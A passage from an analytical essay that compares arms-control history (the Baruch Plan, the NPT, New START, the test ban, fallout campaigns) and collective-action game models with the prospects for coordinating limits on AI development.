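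These estimates are all in months, whereas the number of nuclear-armed states has changed by two in half a century. They describe the typical delay before an ability spreads, which is roughly how long a closed developer can keep a newly dangerous ability out of general use by being cautious. The delay is useful if the developer recognises the danger at once and others use the time to repair software or screen DNA orders. A developer that takes three months to recognise what its model can do has lost most of a four-month lead. Once an open model has the ability, widening the gap later doesn't bring it back under control, because people will already have copies of the model.

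## How many parties must agree to limit it

A catastrophe is less likely when few actors are able to cause one. Many writers think that a limit is also easier to agree on, and lasts longer, when few parties must agree to it. If so, two superpowers should find it easier to restrain themselves than two hundred governments would. This prediction can be checked against several cases in the history of arms control.

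### Why small groups might cooperate more easily

The economist Mancur Olson set out the argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) for benefits that every member of a group enjoys, whether or not they helped to pay. If ten shipowners benefit equally from a lighthouse, each receives a tenth of the benefit their own contribution produces. With a thousand owners, each receives a thousandth. Olson concluded that large groups will provide too little of such benefits unless they can compel members to contribute or reward those who do. In a small group, people also notice when somebody stops paying, and one member may value the lighthouse enough to build it alone.

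Kenneth Oye, a political scientist, applied similar reasoning to states in *Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986), where "anarchy" means that no higher government enforces agreements between them. He argued that cooperation depends on what states stand to gain, how much they care about their future dealings, and how many of them there are. As the number of states grows, they have more to keep track of, and it becomes more likely that one of them will not comply. Violations also become harder to punish. Two states can respond to each other's violations directly, but if one state in fifty cheats, the others may be unable to stop cooperating with it without hurting one another. Oye discusses splitting a large negotiation into smaller ones as one remedy.

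In 1994, the economist Scott Barrett modeled which environmental treaties, such as those on ozone and climate, could survive without an enforcer. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. In his models, such a treaty either had few members or had many but achieved little more than they would have without it. This is because countries have a strong incentive to stay out of a treaty that achieves a lot and enjoy the results anyway.

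### A game with delayed discovery

The following game is an illustration and does not come from any of these authors. In every round, each of $n$ parties chooses whether to restrain itself, which costs it 1. Each act of restraint produces a benefit $B$ that is shared equally, so each party receives $B/n$. Restraint is worthwhile for the group because $B$ is greater than 1, but no party would restrain itself just for its own share because $B$ is less than $n$. If a party cheats, the others find out after $L$ rounds, and all restraint then ends for good. Each party values a gain in the next round at $\delta$ times the same gain now.

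If everyone shows restraint, each party receives $B-1$ in every round. A cheat avoids the cost but also loses its share of the benefit from its own restraint, so it receives $B-B/n$ until the others find out, and nothing afterwards. Adding up all the rounds with their weights, restraint is at least as good as cheating if

$$\frac{B-1}{1-\delta} \ge \left(B-\frac{B}{n}\right)\frac{1-\delta^L}{1-\delta}$$

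Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives

$$\delta^L \ge \frac{n-B}{(n-1)B}$$

A longer detection lag makes the left side smaller, and a larger group makes the right side bigger. If $B$ is 1.5 and $\delta$ is 0.9, two parties can tolerate a lag of up to 10 rounds, ten parties up to 4, and 100 parties up to 3.

This supports Olson and Oye, but the first few additional parties account for nearly all of the effect. Even a million parties could tolerate a lag of 3 rounds. Greater patience can also offset the effect of having more parties. If $\delta$ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the longest lag that 100 parties could tolerate rises from 3 rounds to 8.

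### When more parties make restraint easier

The result depends on the assumption that the parties divide a fixed benefit between them. That would fit a danger of fixed size, with each party responsible for a fraction of it. But one person's safety often takes nothing away from another's. If a laboratory decides against making a contagious virus, for example, everyone is safer.

Suppose instead that each act of restraint gives every party a fixed benefit $b$, which is less than 1. The total benefit of one act is then $nb$, and putting this in place of $B$ changes the condition to

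$$\delta^L \ge \frac{1-b}{(n-1)b}$$

The right side now falls as $n$ grows, so a larger group can tolerate a longer lag. The table compares the two versions, with $b$ set at 0.75 so that both give the same result for two parties.

| Number of parties | Longest tolerable lag if they divide a benefit of 1.5 | Longest tolerable lag if each receives 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 rounds | 10 rounds |
| 10 | 4 rounds | 31 rounds |
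| 100 | 3 rounds | 54 rounds |

In the second version, a party that cheats gains 0.25 per round regardless of group size, but in a group of 100 it eventually loses the benefit of 99 other parties' restraint. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell made a related objection to Olson in 1988, arguing that when a good costs no more to provide for many people than for a few, larger groups may be more likely to provide it.

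The right version depends on whether an extra party adds to the danger or takes over part of it. The second version is closer when each capable actor brings its own risk, as in the formula $1-(1-p)^n$. Having fewer parties is therefore not always better, even in theory.

However, the long lags in the last column depend on the threat that one violation will end everybody's restraint. This makes large agreements fragile. If each party has a 1 per cent chance per round of wrongly appearing to cheat, an agreement between two parties has a 98 per cent chance of surviving a given round, but one between 100 parties has only a 37 per cent chance. A single party that doesn't care about the future would also end the agreement.

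The threat may not be believable either. When two parties divide the benefit and one cheats, the other contributes 1 and gets back 0.75, so it will obviously stop. But when one party in 100 cheats, each of the others still gains 0.485 per round by continuing, almost as much as the 0.5 it gained before. Carrying out the threat would hurt them, and the cheat can work this out.

If parties restrain themselves only when it is in their interest, they will leave the agreement until one more departure would make it worthless to those who remain. Two versions of an example with 100 parties illustrate Barrett's finding. When the parties divide the benefit, 67 of them would restrain themselves, and each would gain only 0.005 per round. In the second version, where general restraint would be worth 74 per round to each party, only two would restrain themselves, and the other 98 would benefit without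 doing so.

A group can avoid this if it can punish only the party that cheats, for instance by cutting off its trade, while keeping the limit in place. *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities had managed shared resources successfully where groups were small, boundaries were clear, and members could monitor one another and apply penalties that increased with the offence.

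### The Baruch Plan had two decisive parties

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international body would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Agreement depended mainly on two parties: the United States, which had the bomb, and the Soviet Union, which was building one. They failed to agree, which suggests that having few parties is not enough to secure a deal.

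Baruch's terms strongly favoured the United States, which would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union would have to open itself to inspection and give up its own programme before then. Baruch also insisted that no country could veto the punishment of a violator, at a time when the United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations. Even without its bombs, the United States would still have people who knew how to make them. The Soviet government proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first, before the system of control was in place.

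Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, emphasises that the Soviet Union would not accept strict monitoring and sanctions. The two explanations are compatible, since inspections are harder to accept from a rival that is keeping its weapons in the meantime.

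The two-party game shows why it matters who goes first. A party loses 0.25 per round if it restrains itself and the other does not. If it has to go first and wait five rounds, the deal is worth accepting only if it thinks the other is at least 35 per cent likely to follow. Stalin had little reason to be that trusting. Reducing the number of parties could not have helped, because there were only two.

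Fairer terms might not have saved the plan. In Asterisk, Robichaud quotes Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet counter-proposal and later became foreign minister. Looking back after 40 years, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and thought Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his either. If Gromyko was right, neither leader wanted the cooperative outcome enough for the game to apply.

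### The Non-Proliferation Treaty had many members and few guarantors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the opposite case, with 191 signatories by Robichaud's count. The states that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share them, and the rest promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, the non-nuclear states would get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear states would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.

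The treaty's terms gave some parties more weight than others. It would take effect when the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other signatories had ratified it, which happened in 1970. France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence because it marked a boundary but did little to stop anyone from crossing it.

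A few powerful states were then mainly responsible for strengthening limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States renewed its promises to defend allies that went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. The main exporters of nuclear equipment drew up a list of items they would sell only to buyers that accepted inspections. These measures changed what other governments stood to gain from a bomb, without requiring them all to trust one another.

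*The Tragedy of Productivity* gives bank runs as an example of a coordination problem that a government solved, in this case with deposit insurance. Millions of depositors could never agree among themselves to leave their money in a shaky bank, but once the government guarantees their savings, they have no reason to rush to withdraw them. Similarly, an American promise to defend West Germany weakened one of West Germany's main reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

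Some countries also reached agreements in smaller groups, as Oye would have advised. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco banned nuclear weapons from Latin America, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed it, with Cuba the last in 1995. Robichaud argues that such treaties let neighbours reassure one another and avoid arms races that none of them wanted.

The guarantors had their own reasons for doing this. Trager points out that states allowed to keep a weapon have an incentive to stop others from getting it. Hatz reports a related argument that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping further spread. The bargain restrained the guarantors themselves much less. According to Robichaud, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the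 Cold War ended.

The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that a large membership is not a major obstacle when a few strong states do most of the enforcement and most members are giving up weapons they could do without. It is weaker evidence that a treaty can restrain states determined to build them. Pakistan built its weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

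### New START had two parties, and its limits have lapsed

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, the long-range weapons each could use to strike the other's homeland. Signed in 2010, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It could be extended only once, for up to five years, and the two governments extended it in 2021. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, including inspections, but said it would keep to the limits on numbers. The treaty expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it.

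Russia had offered to observe the warhead limit for another year if the United States did the same. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*, a Vietnamese report that draws on the Russian state broadcaster RT, relays Moscow's statement that it received no answer. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a Russian newspaper article from six months after the treaty expired, reports that Washington declined and wanted a better agreement that included China. Washington also has American critics. Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for such treaties, writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration has failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China since the treaty ended.

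The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

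New START should have been among the easiest limits to keep, because only two governments had to agree and they had decades of practice. One weakness was that both knew when the treaty would end. In the repeated game, the only penalty for cheating is the loss of future restraint, and this penalty disappears as a known last round approaches. The formula assumes no last round. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with a fixed term, of 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

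The two sides also no longer agree on who the necessary parties are. Washington wants China included, while Moscow, VietNamNet reports, says it cannot ignore the British and French arsenals. If both had their way, the negotiation would grow from two parties to five. China has little reason to join. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and explains that Beijing wants those two to make large cuts first.

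The American demand may be sincere, since a limit shared with Russia is worth less if China is free to keep building. But insisting on including a country that is almost certain to refuse is also a convenient way to avoid a limit. Either way, governments partly choose and argue over how many parties are necessary, so that number can't simply be treated as a fact about the technology that explains whether they succeed.

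### Weapons that powerful states can do without

Trager explains the success of arms limits mainly by their effect on powerful countries, rather than by the number of parties. His general rule is that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". He argues that the bans on chemical and biological weapons were comparatively easy because some powerful countries thought these weapons less effective than others they had. Cheating therefore mattered less, and strict monitoring was less essential.

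In the repeated game, a less useful weapon means a lower cost of restraint. If restraint costs $c$ instead of 1, the condition for 100 parties who divide a benefit of 1.5 becomes

$$\delta^L \ge \frac{100c-1.5}{99 \times 1.5}$$

At a cost of 0.5, these 100 parties can tolerate a lag of 10 rounds, the same as two parties at the full cost. Halving the cost of restraint helps this group as much as cutting it from 100 parties to two. A party will hold back without any agreement if the cost falls below its own share of the benefit from its restraint. President Nixon came close to this in 1969, when he renounced biological weapons for the United States before a treaty banned them.

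Membership numbers also support Trager's argument. The chemical and biological weapons bans each have more than 180 member states and remain in force, while the two-party New START has lapsed. Trager adds that the chemical convention provides for monitoring and the biological one does not, because governments considered chemical weapons more effective on the battlefield. This offers a further test of the argument by linking a weapon's value to a treaty's design as well as its existence.

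But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it on a large scale, which suggests it thought the weapons were useful. It may have signed because the convention had no inspections. Trager still thinks the ban reduced the weapons' influence, because scientists could not admit to working on them. His general rule also seems too strong. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, even though both had recently spent heavily on them.

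Trager could reply that equal sacrifices leave the balance of power between two rivals roughly unchanged. That is reasonable, and it would also explain why the unequal Baruch Plan failed. But it changes the claim from how useful a weapon is to who gains from the limit. We also risk circular reasoning if we infer that a weapon was not very useful from the fact that states gave it up. Nixon's decision avoids this problem because it came before the treaty, but we lack similar evidence for some governments.

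The talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, do little to show which of the two explanations is better. Trager reports that after eight years of discussion in Geneva, governments barely managed to agree on ten more days of talks. The powerful states expected the weapons to become more useful, as his theory requires. But the forum also works by consensus, so any member could block a rule, which fits the argument about numbers.

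### Whether AI has many necessary parties or few

*The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that coordination is harder for AI than for earlier weapons because AI has many developers. One reason it gives is the cost of entry. Nuclear weapons cost billions of dollars, whereas frontier AI, according to the paper, costs hundreds of millions, and the price is falling.

The paper's formal result supports the claim less than it might seem to. It proves that all parties will defect if there are two or more independent actors, each one's defection harms the others, each is always better off defecting, all would nevertheless prefer general restraint, and nobody can enforce it. The result therefore applies equally to two superpowers and to 200 companies that meet these conditions.

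The number of actors matters only in the paper's "Tragedy Index", which scores each of these five conditions at 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 and takes the fifth root of the product. Nuclear rivalry has an index of 1,000 and future transformative AI has an index of 3,981. For number of actors, the paper scores AI at 1,000 and nuclear rivalry at 10. If AI also scored 10, its index would fall to 1,585, still above nuclear rivalry's but much closer.

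For today's AI competition, the paper suggests lower scores and an index of about 1,000, though its formula gives 1,585. If the number of actors were scored at 10, the formula would give 631, which is below the index for nuclear rivalry. The claim that present-day AI is harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons therefore depends on how the actors are counted. The scores are also the author's judgements, on a scale he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

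The paper's historical evidence does not isolate the effect of the number of parties either. It cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine as confirmation of its theory, because both sides went from dozens of drones to thousands per month within two years. But that war had only two main parties. States have also banned chemical and biological weapons outright, even though the paper rates the barriers to making them as only moderate, well below those for nuclear weapons. Its stronger points are that AI is extremely valuable to both armies and economies and that violations would be hard to detect. Both would be obstacles even with only two developers.

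Kluth's opinion column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* treats AI as a contest between the United States and China and between a few companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It assumes without argument that these are the players who matter. Kluth notes that rivals who play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can reach stability, and he thinks this happened in the Cold War. But he considers AI too unstable for that comparison and prefers the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

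He hopes the two countries can turn the contest into a stag hunt, where hunters who work together catch a stag but one who defects gets only a rabbit. Each party in this game wants to cooperate as long as it expects the others to, so it helps to have fewer parties. If every hunter is 90 per cent likely to cooperate, independently of the rest, a hunter who cooperates has a 90 per cent chance of catching the stag with one partner, but a 39 per cent chance with nine partners who are all needed.

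There is good evidence that some limits on AI depend on only a few parties. The United States and China hold most of the world's computing power, and each government can bind its own companies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of hockey players, who would all be safer in helmets but go without them for a slight advantage until the league requires them. If the two governments each imposed limits on their own companies in the same way, an agreement between them could cover most frontier training. It would probably also need the cooperation of the places that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them.

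Trager's proposal for autonomous weapons takes a similar approach. A small number of states would be allowed to develop them, which would give those states a reason to stop others, while states that abstained would receive security guarantees. Hatz notes the usual objection that such clubs entrench the division between advanced countries and all others. The Baruch Plan failed partly for this reason, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty overcame the objection by offering the excluded states protection and technology. An AI club would have to offer something comparable, and access to a slightly weaker model might not be enough.

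Once a company publishes an open-weight model, the developer or its government can no longer limit it alone, because everyone who has a copy must agree.

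## Whether visible damage leads to control

The necessary parties have to want a limit before they can agree on one, and visible harm is an obvious reason to want it. Before such harm produces a rule, people have to notice it, identify its cause and decide who is responsible, and enough of them have to keep demanding action until a government or an industry gives in. Even if each of these four steps were 80 per cent likely once the one before it had happened, a rule would follow only about 41 per cent of the time ($0.8^4$). Nuclear testing is the best case for following the whole sequence, which took nine years.

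### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its 15-megaton yield was about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and two and a half times what the designers expected. One form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would not react, added greatly to the explosion. The wind carried radioactive coral dust over inhabited islands to the east, and the US Navy evacuated more than 200 islanders, some only after two days. Many who were children at the time later developed thyroid tumours.

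The dust also fell on the Lucky Dragon No. 5, a Japanese tuna boat outside the danger zone the Americans had declared. Its 23 crew members had burns and radiation sickness by the time they reached port two weeks later, and the radio operator died in September. Japanese scientists analysed the dust and identified its source. Inspectors destroyed hundreds of tonnes of contaminated fish, and tens of millions of people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

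The public saw the harm and learned its cause within weeks, but the United States was not as quick to accept responsibility. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the boat must have been inside the danger zone and that chemicals in the coral had probably caused the burns. In 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million without accepting legal liability.

The Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations in April 1954 to stop the tests. The United States, which governed the islands on the UN's behalf, went on testing there until 1958. The people who suffered most from Bravo had very little influence over whether testing continued. The ash had also affected Japan, which had a free press and a large fishing industry, and this mattered more. So did the call for a halt to testing that Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, made a month after the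 explosion.

### Fallout in milk and teeth

Bravo's victims were few and easy to identify, but most of the people exposed to fallout had no symptoms and lived thousands of miles from any test. They worried most about strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission with a half-life of about 29 years. It settles on grass, and cows that eat the grass pass it into their milk. Because the body treats strontium like calcium, children who drink the milk build it into their bones and teeth.

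People cannot see or taste strontium-90, so detecting it required measurement. In 1959 the magazine Consumer Reports published measurements of strontium-90 in milk from dozens of North American cities. The year before, scientists and residents in St Louis had begun collecting children's baby teeth, and they eventually gathered about 300,000. Teeth absorb strontium as they form, so researchers could use the collection to measure how much had reached children born in each year. The first results, published in Science in November 1961, showed a rise during the early 1950s.

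The teeth proved that children had been exposed to fallout, but not that any child was ill. Officials replied that the doses were small compared with natural radiation. No doctor could trace a particular case of leukaemia to a particular test, and eminent scientists, including Linus Pauling and Edward Teller, disagreed in public about how many people fallout would harm. The US National Cancer Institute did not publish its estimate for radioactive iodine, another product of the tests, until 1997. It estimated that the Nevada tests would cause about 10,000 to 75,000 thyroid cancers among Americans. The campaign for a ban therefore relied on measured contamination and estimated injuries, which were visible damage only in a loose sense, as the ozone hole would be later.

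Demand for control lasted because the tests kept producing new measurements. In January 1958, Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. According to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observed a moratorium on testing from November 1958 to September 1961. The Soviet Union then resumed testing, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of American women marched against the arms race. There were more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any other year.

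On 5 August 1963 the same three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In a television address about the treaty, President Kennedy spoke of children with cancer in their bones and leukaemia in their blood, and said their number was not a statistical matter.

It is hard to say how much concern about fallout contributed to the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Kennedy also hoped that a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty may have exempted underground tests because they spread little fallout, or because the governments could not agree about on-site inspections for them. However, it forbids underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders, which suggests that fallout did matter.

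### What the treaty stopped

If the treaty had controlled nuclear testing, the number of tests should have fallen sharply after 1963. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* lists 2,058 explosions by year, country and type. The table totals the figures for the ten years to the end of 1963 and the ten years after.

| Period | US, Soviet and British tests in the air or under water | US, Soviet and British tests underground | French and Chinese tests of all kinds |
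|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–1963 | 402 | 135 | 9 |
| 1964–1973 | 0 | 566 | 60 |

The three signatories stopped testing in the air and carried out slightly more tests in total than before. In 1962 they and France exploded 117 devices in the air and 61 underground. In 1964 there were 59 tests underground and one in the air, China's first. Seventy per cent of all tests since 1945 took place after the treaty year.

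This was partly deliberate. The American military chiefs made their support for the treaty conditional on a vigorous underground testing programme, and the United States was well prepared for one. By the end of 1963 it had carried out 132 underground tests, compared with the Soviet Union's two.

The totals understate the treaty's effect. The decade before the treaty included a testing moratorium of almost three years, and outside the moratorium the three governments tested about 75 times a year, compared with 57 a year after the treaty. Underground tests were also much smaller. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that all atmospheric tests had a combined yield of about 440 megatons, while all underground tests, though nearly three times as numerous, had a combined yield of about 90. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton bomb of 1961 was too large to test underground. The treaty therefore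 ended tests of the largest weapons, but governments went on developing new warheads for another three decades.

It also reduced the damage that people had complained about. A fully contained underground explosion emits negligible fallout compared with one in the air, according to the United Nations, but one that breaks through to the surface can release a lot. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* notes that many underground tests leaked this way.

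France repeated the pattern about a decade later. It had not signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and it exploded 46 bombs in the air over the Pacific between 1966 and 1974. Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in 1973. From 1975 France tested only underground, where it carried out 147 more tests.

Underground testing mostly ended with the Cold War. The number of tests worldwide fell from 47 in 1987 to 18 in 1990 and one in 1993, and negotiators completed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions in 1996. The treaty has still not come into force, but only North Korea has tested since 1998. Visible harm also played some part. In 1989 radioactive gas escaped from an underground test in Kazakhstan, and the protest movement that followed helped to close the site two years later. Underground tests had been leaking for decades, but by then the Soviet government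 had become willing to tolerate protest and had much less use for new warheads.

### Hiroshima as an advertisement

Fallout was an unwanted by-product, and governments could get rid of most of it without giving up anything they valued greatly. But governments acquire the bomb for its power to destroy cities, and evidence that a weapon works can persuade other states that they need it.

Soviet spies had been reporting on the American bomb project for years, and the Soviet Union had run a modest programme of its own since 1943. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned it into a crash programme under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD, which ran the Soviet police and labour camps. During those two weeks, the US government published an official account of how its scientists had built the bomb. The account left out many important details but confirmed which general methods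 worked.

Deudney finds in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that nuclear destruction created a demand for control. From 1945 until about 1960, the people who thought hardest about nuclear weapons mostly believed that survival required a new world political order, and many of them thought there was little time to create it. He describes how a handful of great powers instead mobilised rapidly and built tens of thousands of weapons, with an explosive force of several tonnes of TNT for every person on the planet. The demand for a new order became marginal during the Cold War, when the arsenals were at their largest, and the order was never created.

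The damage was also less obvious to people at the time than it is now. The occupation authorities in Japan censored reports about radiation sickness and the survivors. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings, and many credited them with ending the war. People who see the same ruins can disagree about whether they show a danger or a success.

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have limited the use of nuclear weapons more than their possession. On 10 August 1945 Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission, and he told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that revulsion at the bombings gradually became a taboo that restrained later American presidents, even when their opponents could not retaliate with nuclear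 weapons. Her argument is plausible for the Korean War, though fear of a wider war and doubts about the bomb's military value were also reasons not to use it.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern retold this history as a parable about the future of an unnamed technology, which he reveals at the end to be nuclear fission. He argues that nuclear weapons were an easy test for political leaders because the physics was well established, leading scientists gave warnings, an early version had killed a great many people, and leaders had several years to act before a rival could catch up. In his view, they still did nothing meaningful. He expects AI to be harder to understand and more useful to civilians, with less chance of a clear warning in time, so he concludes that leaders will fail again.

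The parable's lesson depends on what counts as meaningful action. Its hero, modelled on the mathematician John von Neumann, wants his country to threaten its rival with destruction unless the rival accepts inspection. Gwern's readers objected that this policy would have needed inspectors in every laboratory worldwide and would probably have started the war it was meant to prevent. A government could reject this plan without ignoring the danger. Readers also pointed to later efforts to stop proliferation and reduce arsenals.

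I think another weakness of the parable is that nuclear weapons were not the easier case in every respect. Hiroshima made the bomb's danger unusually clear, but the same destructive power made the bomb unusually attractive. Other governments may likewise want an AI system like one that did great damage exactly as an attacker intended. They have less reason to copy a system that damages the organisation running it, and in that case the history of fallout may be the better guide. Gwern is right that a disaster does not guarantee a response, but his argument doesn't establish that the response will always be as weak as it was in 1945.

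### More victims may not mean more demand

Paul Slovic, an American psychologist, argues that demand for control often does not increase with the number of victims, because people become less sensitive to each additional death as the total rises. He calls this psychic numbing, a term the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had used for the survivors of Hiroshima.

In a 1997 experiment, David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people to imagine deciding on a $10 million grant to a medical research institute. Each participant stated the minimum number of lives the institute's work would have to save to deserve the money. The median answer was 9,000 lives when a disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Nearly two-thirds of the participants set a higher minimum when the disease threatened more people. They seem to have judged partly by the proportion of people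 saved, so that saving 9,000 lives seemed less valuable when more people were at risk.

The grants were imaginary, and some participants may have expected an institute working on a bigger problem to achieve more. Slovic also studied how people respond to individual victims. In a 2007 experiment he ran with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, people who had just earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 to help one named girl in Mali, but only $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. A much larger replication in 2023 found no such effect. This evidence is too weak to support the idea that the St Louis survey succeeded because people respond strongly to a single child's tooth.

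Surveys suggest another reason demand can fade. Howard Schuman and colleagues reported in 1986 that many Americans thought a nuclear war was fairly likely, yet few named it as the country's most important problem. They saw nuclear war as far in the future or as something they could do nothing about, whereas unemployment and inflation affected them immediately. Fallout suited a mass campaign better because parents were buying contaminated milk every week and three governments could stop the contamination with one specific act.

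### COVID-19 and a disputed cause

Few disasters have been as visible as COVID-19. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the pandemic led to about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The sequence stopped at the second step, because investigators still disagree about the cause. The virus may have passed to people from animals, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, or it may have escaped from a laboratory in the same city. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group gave more weight to the animal origin but said that it could not exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the data the group needed.

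Who is to blame for COVID-19, and which rules are needed, dep ​end on where the virus came from. An animal origin is a reason to restrict the wildlife trade, and China banned the trade and eating of most wild land animals in February 2020, when almost everyone suspected the Wuhan market. If the virus came from a laboratory, that is a reason to restrict experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Many virologists opposed strict limits on their work. Because the origin was disputed, each side could regard the other's preferred rule as a distraction.

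American rules on risky research did change, but slowly. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that would have required closer review of experiments likely to make a pathogen more transmissible or more lethal. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. His order also stopped federal funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended it at home until the new policy was ready. Officials had 120 days to write the policy but missed the deadline in September 2025. The order also required officials to revise the federal framework for screening DNA orders, but screening was still not compulsory in January 2026, as Amodei complained.

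International rules had a similar history. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none, with 11 abstentions. It mainly covers surveillance and the sharing of vaccines and pathogen samples, and contains comparatively little about laboratories. Countries cannot sign it until they agree an annex on samples, for which they set a deadline of May 2026. Amendments to the older International Health Regulations took effect in September 2025, but the United States rejected them, and it left the WHO in January 2026.

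Millions of deaths led to a suspension of funding in one country and a treaty that did not settle its hardest question. A much smaller accident had a larger effect on laboratories. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, caught smallpox and died. She worked above a laboratory that kept the virus, and the official inquiry traced her infection to it. By 1984 only two places officially held the virus, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

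The comparison suggests that a clear cause can matter more than the number of deaths. It isn't entirely fair, because smallpox had by then disappeared outside laboratories, and most laboratories lost little by giving up their samples. A reasonable suspicion that a laboratory caused the last pandemic could be enough to justify limiting the riskiest experiments, so that a laboratory doesn't cause the next one. But the lack of proof has made those limits easier to postpone.

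### Groups facing a stated risk

If damage doesn't reliably lead to control, it matters whether people will act on a risk before anyone has been hurt. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested this with a game in which six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they all lost their remaining money with a stated probability.

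Of the ten groups facing a 90 per cent probability of loss, five reached the target, compared with one of the ten at 50 per cent and none of the ten at 10 per cent. The other five groups at 90 per cent failed even though the players knew the rules, the target and the odds.

At the two lower risks, groups have nothing to gain on average from reaching the target, so their failures there are less troubling. A player who pays a fair share keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 at the 90 per cent risk, €20 at the 50 per cent risk and €36 at the 10 per cent risk. The experiment shows that people respond to the size of a stated risk, but that even a large risk does not ensure that they will coordinate.

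Unequal resources make the burden less fair. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports a repeat of the game at the 90 per cent risk, in which some groups had unequal starting sums, from €20 to €60. Participants with less money gave up a larger share of it. Governments with little to spare may be less willing to make that sacrifice than students in a laboratory.

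### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's players knew how much they had to contribute. Scott Barrett, whose models of environmental treaties appeared earlier, and the economist Astrid Dannenberg examined what happens when players don't know that amount (*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, 2012). They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student started with €31 and could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost a further €15.

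Before buying chips, the students each proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but both were non-binding. They then played once for real. In one version, the group needed 150 chips. In another, it also needed 150, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the other two versions, the required number could be anything from 100 to 200, and a computerised wheel chose it only after everybody had paid.

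| What the students knew | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
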